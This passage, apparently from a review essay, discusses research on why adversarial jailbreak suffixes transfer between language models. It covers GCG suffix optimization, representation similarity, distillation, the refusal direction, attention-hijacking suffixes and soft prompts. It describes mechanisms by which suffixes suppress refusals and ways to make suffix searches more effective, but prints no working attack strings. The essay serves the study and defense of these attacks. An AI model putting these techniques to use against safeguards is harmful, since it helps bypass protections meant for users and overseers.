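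A target model could score high on this measure even if only 1% of the inputs jailbreak it, provided those inputs were the strongest on the source model, so the measure is not a transfer rate. Averaging the two directions for each pair also hides cases where jailbreaks transfer well in only one direction. The result may therefore be compatible with triggers failing to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2, neither of which was among the 20 models.

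The trend was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these. They make 15 pairs, and in four of those pairs both models came from the same family. Models in a family usually share training data and methods, so the correlation can't show whether similar representations cause transfer or just accompany other similarities.

At least 24 of the 33 strategies are not optimized suffixes. They include role play, persuasion, formatting instructions and encoded requests, which work only if the model can decode them. Two models may therefore respond alike to some of these inputs because they have the same skills. Two other strategies use GCG suffixes, but their names suggest the suffixes came from earlier studies. If so, the search that produced them used neither model in a pair.

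### Training a source model on the target's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues also tested whether making models more similar improves transfer. For three pairs of models from different families, they used distillation, training the source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 examples of the source model's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

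Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen-2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Qwen and Gemma shared about 59% of their neighbours after training, up from 44%. The increase of 0.14 is large, since similarity rarely exceeded 0.5 between any two of the 20 models. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because both had already been trained on much the same data.

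Transfer improved for all three pairs in two tests, although Angell and colleagues show the size of the improvement only in charts. In the first test, they selected jailbreaks from the fixed set that were strong on the source model and measured how well these worked on the target, before and after distillation. Neither the target nor the jailbreaks changed, so the improvement means only that strength on the distilled model better predicted which jailbreaks would work on the target. Distillation could also have changed how many jailbreaks passed the strength threshold, leaving a smaller and stronger selection.

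The second test is more relevant to triggers because the researchers created new attacks. They used GCG to optimize suffixes on each source model before and after distillation. The suffixes from the distilled models transferred better to the targets at every strength threshold.

Unlike the comparison of 20 models, this was an intervention. It shows that training a source model on harmless answers from the target can make suffixes transfer better, but not that greater similarity was the reason, because distillation also changes a model's style, skills and perhaps its refusals. Similarity also rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, and transfer did not closely follow that pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

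A useful control would be to train the source model on harmless answers from a third model. If suffixes then transferred to the original target just as well, the cause would be additional training in general, not imitation of the target.

### Did ChatGPT's answers make Vicuna a better source model?

Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The distillation experiment makes this more plausible, since it shows that training one model on another's harmless answers can be enough to help suffixes transfer from the first to the second. But that experiment targeted open models, and the user-shared conversations Vicuna was trained on may have included refusals as well as harmless answers.

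The 2023 results only partly fit the conjecture. Suffixes made on Vicuna alone worked far better on OpenAI's models than on Claude, as expected if imitation helps, but the Claude models may also have been harder to attack. The reported success rate on PaLM-2 was almost as high as on OpenAI's models, even though Vicuna had not learned from PaLM-2. However, PaLM-2 was scored more generously, so the real difference may be larger.

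Later results from Du and colleagues count against a strong version of the conjecture. Suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo much less often than suffixes from LLaMA-3-8B. OpenAI may have defended its models against Vicuna suffixes after the 2023 study, so these results don't rule out an earlier effect of imitation. They do suggest that any lasting advantage from training on ChatGPT's answers doesn't outweigh other differences between source models.

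A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on answers from different chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, then optimize several suffixes on each copy. If the conjecture is right, each copy's suffixes should work best on the chat model whose answers it was trained on. Comparing Vicuna with other open models can't show whether the conjecture is right, because the models differ in too many other ways.

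### Suffixes that push a model away from refusal

The similarity score covers a model's whole representation. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues focused on the part connected with refusal. They built on a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses. Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

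The refusal direction is the difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation vector at the last token of a prompt, taken from the layer where the resulting direction changes refusals most effectively. If $\mathbf{a}_p$ is the vector for a harmful prompt and $\mathbf{a}_{ps}$ is the vector for the same prompt with a suffix, three quantities follow:

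- Refusal connectivity is $\mathbf{a}_p\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which measures how strongly the prompt activates the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is $\mathbf{a}_p\cdot\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{a}_{ps}\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which measures how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the remaining change, at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$.

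For example, suppose $\mathbf{r}$ is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a prompt's activations from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The prompt's refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The researchers used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts on each of four models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 prompts, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They used a regression to estimate how the three quantities related to success. The last two rows of the table show a smaller analysis of transfer between models, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

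| Where the suffixes were made and tested | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 to Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen to Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |

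Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. On Qwen, the regression predicts that a typical suffix works on a typical prompt about 3% of the time. If push is one standard deviation higher, the predicted rate rises to about 39%.

Suffix push had a positive coefficient on all four models and the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. The role of the orthogonal shift is less clear, because on its own it was associated with success on every model, but its coefficient turned negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 once the regression included the other quantities. Similarity in meaning between two prompts only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

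The first four rows explain universality better than transfer, because those suffixes were tested only on the model they came from. Ball and colleagues tested transfer only between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen gave results similar to those within Qwen. In the other direction, too few suffixes worked for the regression to find a significant effect, so the result doesn't show that push is unimportant there.

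The researchers probably measured push in the target model. If so, the positive result means that Llama's suffixes worked on Qwen when they moved Qwen's activations away from refusal. But it leaves open the main question of why tokens chosen to change one model's output would also move another model's activations that way. To answer it, researchers would need to compare each suffix's push in the source model with its push in the target.

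The correlation is also less surprising than its size suggests. The researchers chose the layer where the direction had the most effect on refusals and measured activations just before the model began its answer. A large push may therefore be a sign that the model is about to comply, however the suffix caused this.

Two interventions give some evidence that these quantities influence success. In the first, the researchers rephrased prompts to activate the refusal direction more or less strongly. Success changed as expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2), and rephrasing can also change other features of a prompt.

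In the second experiment, they changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. The average success rate across prompts rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below 1.4% at the two strongest settings. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at the best setting. Choosing the best of six settings exaggerates the gains a little, and neither experiment tested whether the new suffixes worked better on other models.

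### Suffixes that dominate attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines how a suffix might produce such a push. In chat models, a few fixed tokens after the user's message mark where the answer begins. At these tokens, the model collects information from the message through attention, which adds up contributions from all earlier tokens.

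The researchers optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. Universality can therefore arise even when a suffix is optimized for only one request, but it varies widely between suffixes.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested which connections matter by blocking attention from the suffix to different parts of the text in 1,000 successful attacks. Blocking it to the tokens just before the answer almost always made the attack fail. They also copied the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one for the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This is strong evidence that the suffixes work through their connection to those tokens on this model.

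They measured a suffix's dominance as its share of the attention output at the last token before the answer:

$$D=\frac{\mathbf{y}_s\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the total attention output and $\mathbf{y}_s$ is the suffix's contribution. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0), and the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including jailbreaks written by people, while the harmful request contributed much less than usual. This could explain the push away from refusal, since a request that contributes little should be less likely to trigger a refusal.

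The evidence linking dominance to universality is correlational. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The correlation also held when the researchers measured dominance only on requests the model had refused, so it was not just a by-product of successful attacks.

An intervention supports the link between attention and attack success. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the tokens before the answer, without first identifying the suffix. The table shows the effect on a set of GCG attacks chosen so that about 60% worked on the unchanged model.

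| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on two general ability tests fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the search to encourage attention to the suffix, average universality rose on all three models, for example from 11% to 21% on Gemma2.

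Subhash and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in a sentiment classifier but found no conclusive evidence that the trigger tokens received unusual attention. Dominance may therefore be specific to chat models or to attacks on refusals, and may not explain the 2019 triggers.

None of these experiments moved a suffix from one model to another. They show that models from three families share a weakness, but exploiting it might require different tokens for each model. If dominance explains transfer, suffixes that dominate attention in the source model and also work on the target should dominate attention in the target too. Researchers could test this by running each prompt through the target model once, before it generates any text.

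### Why attacks on activations rarely transfer

Similar representations can mean that two models arrange texts in the same pattern, or that they also use the same coordinates for that pattern. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why this distinction matters. Text suffixes can transfer between language models, but two earlier studies found that adversarial images did not transfer between vision-language models, which take both images and text. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks can transfer when they change a model's input, but usually not when they change its activations.

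Their proof uses two models that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and calculates its output as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x)$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix such as a rotation. The two matrices cancel out, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ directly to both representations, the first output changes by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the second by $\mathbf{w}\cdot Q\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

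Suppose $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ are both (1, 0), so the attack raises the first model's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is (0, 1), and the second model's output doesn't change. If $Q$ is instead a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first model has, on average, about 1.2% as large an effect on the second, and is as likely to lower the output as to raise it.

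Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Universal patterns added to the images transferred well, while patterns added to the activations transferred much less. Models can therefore be vulnerable to the same input patterns even if their activations use different coordinates.

In language models, soft prompts that got one model past its refusals had almost no effect on independently developed models, even when their vectors had the right length. The attacks were unstable, which limits this conclusion, but they transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning.

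For the same text, the fine-tuned versions' activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The average for independent models was below 0.05. Yet some independent pairs scored up to 0.99 on centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange texts, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. A similar arrangement therefore doesn't seem to be enough for soft prompts to transfer.

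Text triggers don't need shared coordinates to transfer, because each model converts the text into its own vectors. This fits the 2019 result that SNLI triggers found with GloVe vectors also worked with ELMo. It also makes the neighbour score of Angell and colleagues, which ignores rotation, a reasonable measure for text attacks.

However, the proof doesn't show that text triggers must transfer, because it assumes that both models respond identically to every input, including gibberish. Real models trained for the same purpose may agree on ordinary text but respond differently to strings unlike anything in their training data. The theory removes one obstacle to transfer but doesn't explain why two models would respond to the same gibberish in the same way.

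Gupta and colleagues optimized text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, without any images. A single suffix could have a success rate of 0% on one target and 100% on another. Transfer seemed stronger when the target was built on the same language model as the sources. Those models share both training data and starting weights, so either or both could explain this pattern.

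### Are shared representations a result of shared data?

The explanations based on data and on representations can both be true, because a model's representations come largely from its training data. In the distillation experiment, Angell and colleagues changed what the source model learned from, and its representations became more like the target's. If this greater similarity improved transfer, then the data affected transfer through the representations. The theory of non-robust features also links data to transfer through what models learn, since the features exist in the data before any model learns them.

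The data explains most of the effect of some triggers, such as the SNLI words found by counting, without any measure of representations. Models must represent those words in a way that affects their answers, but this adds little to the explanation.

Representations could explain more when two models learn different things from the same data, as ESIM and DA did with "whatsoever". Comparing the models' representations might show why some words transfer and others don't, which counting words can't do.

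Similar representations can also come from sources other than a common dataset. The fine-tuned Llama models had nearly the same coordinates because they started from the same weights, even though their fine-tuning data differed. More broadly, Angell and colleagues support their account by citing the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models trained on different data, and even different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. If so, triggers could transfer between models with no training text in common. This is hard to test on current chat models because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, they all learn from some approximation of the whole internet.

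To separate the effect of similar representations from that of shared training data, researchers could change one while holding the other fixed. They could train two models on the same data but penalize one for arranging texts as the other does. They could also train two models on different data while rewarding them for arranging a common set of texts alike. If triggers transferred poorly in the first case and well in the second, similar representations would be the more direct cause. The opposite result would suggest that triggers depend on patterns in the data that these similarity measures don't capture.
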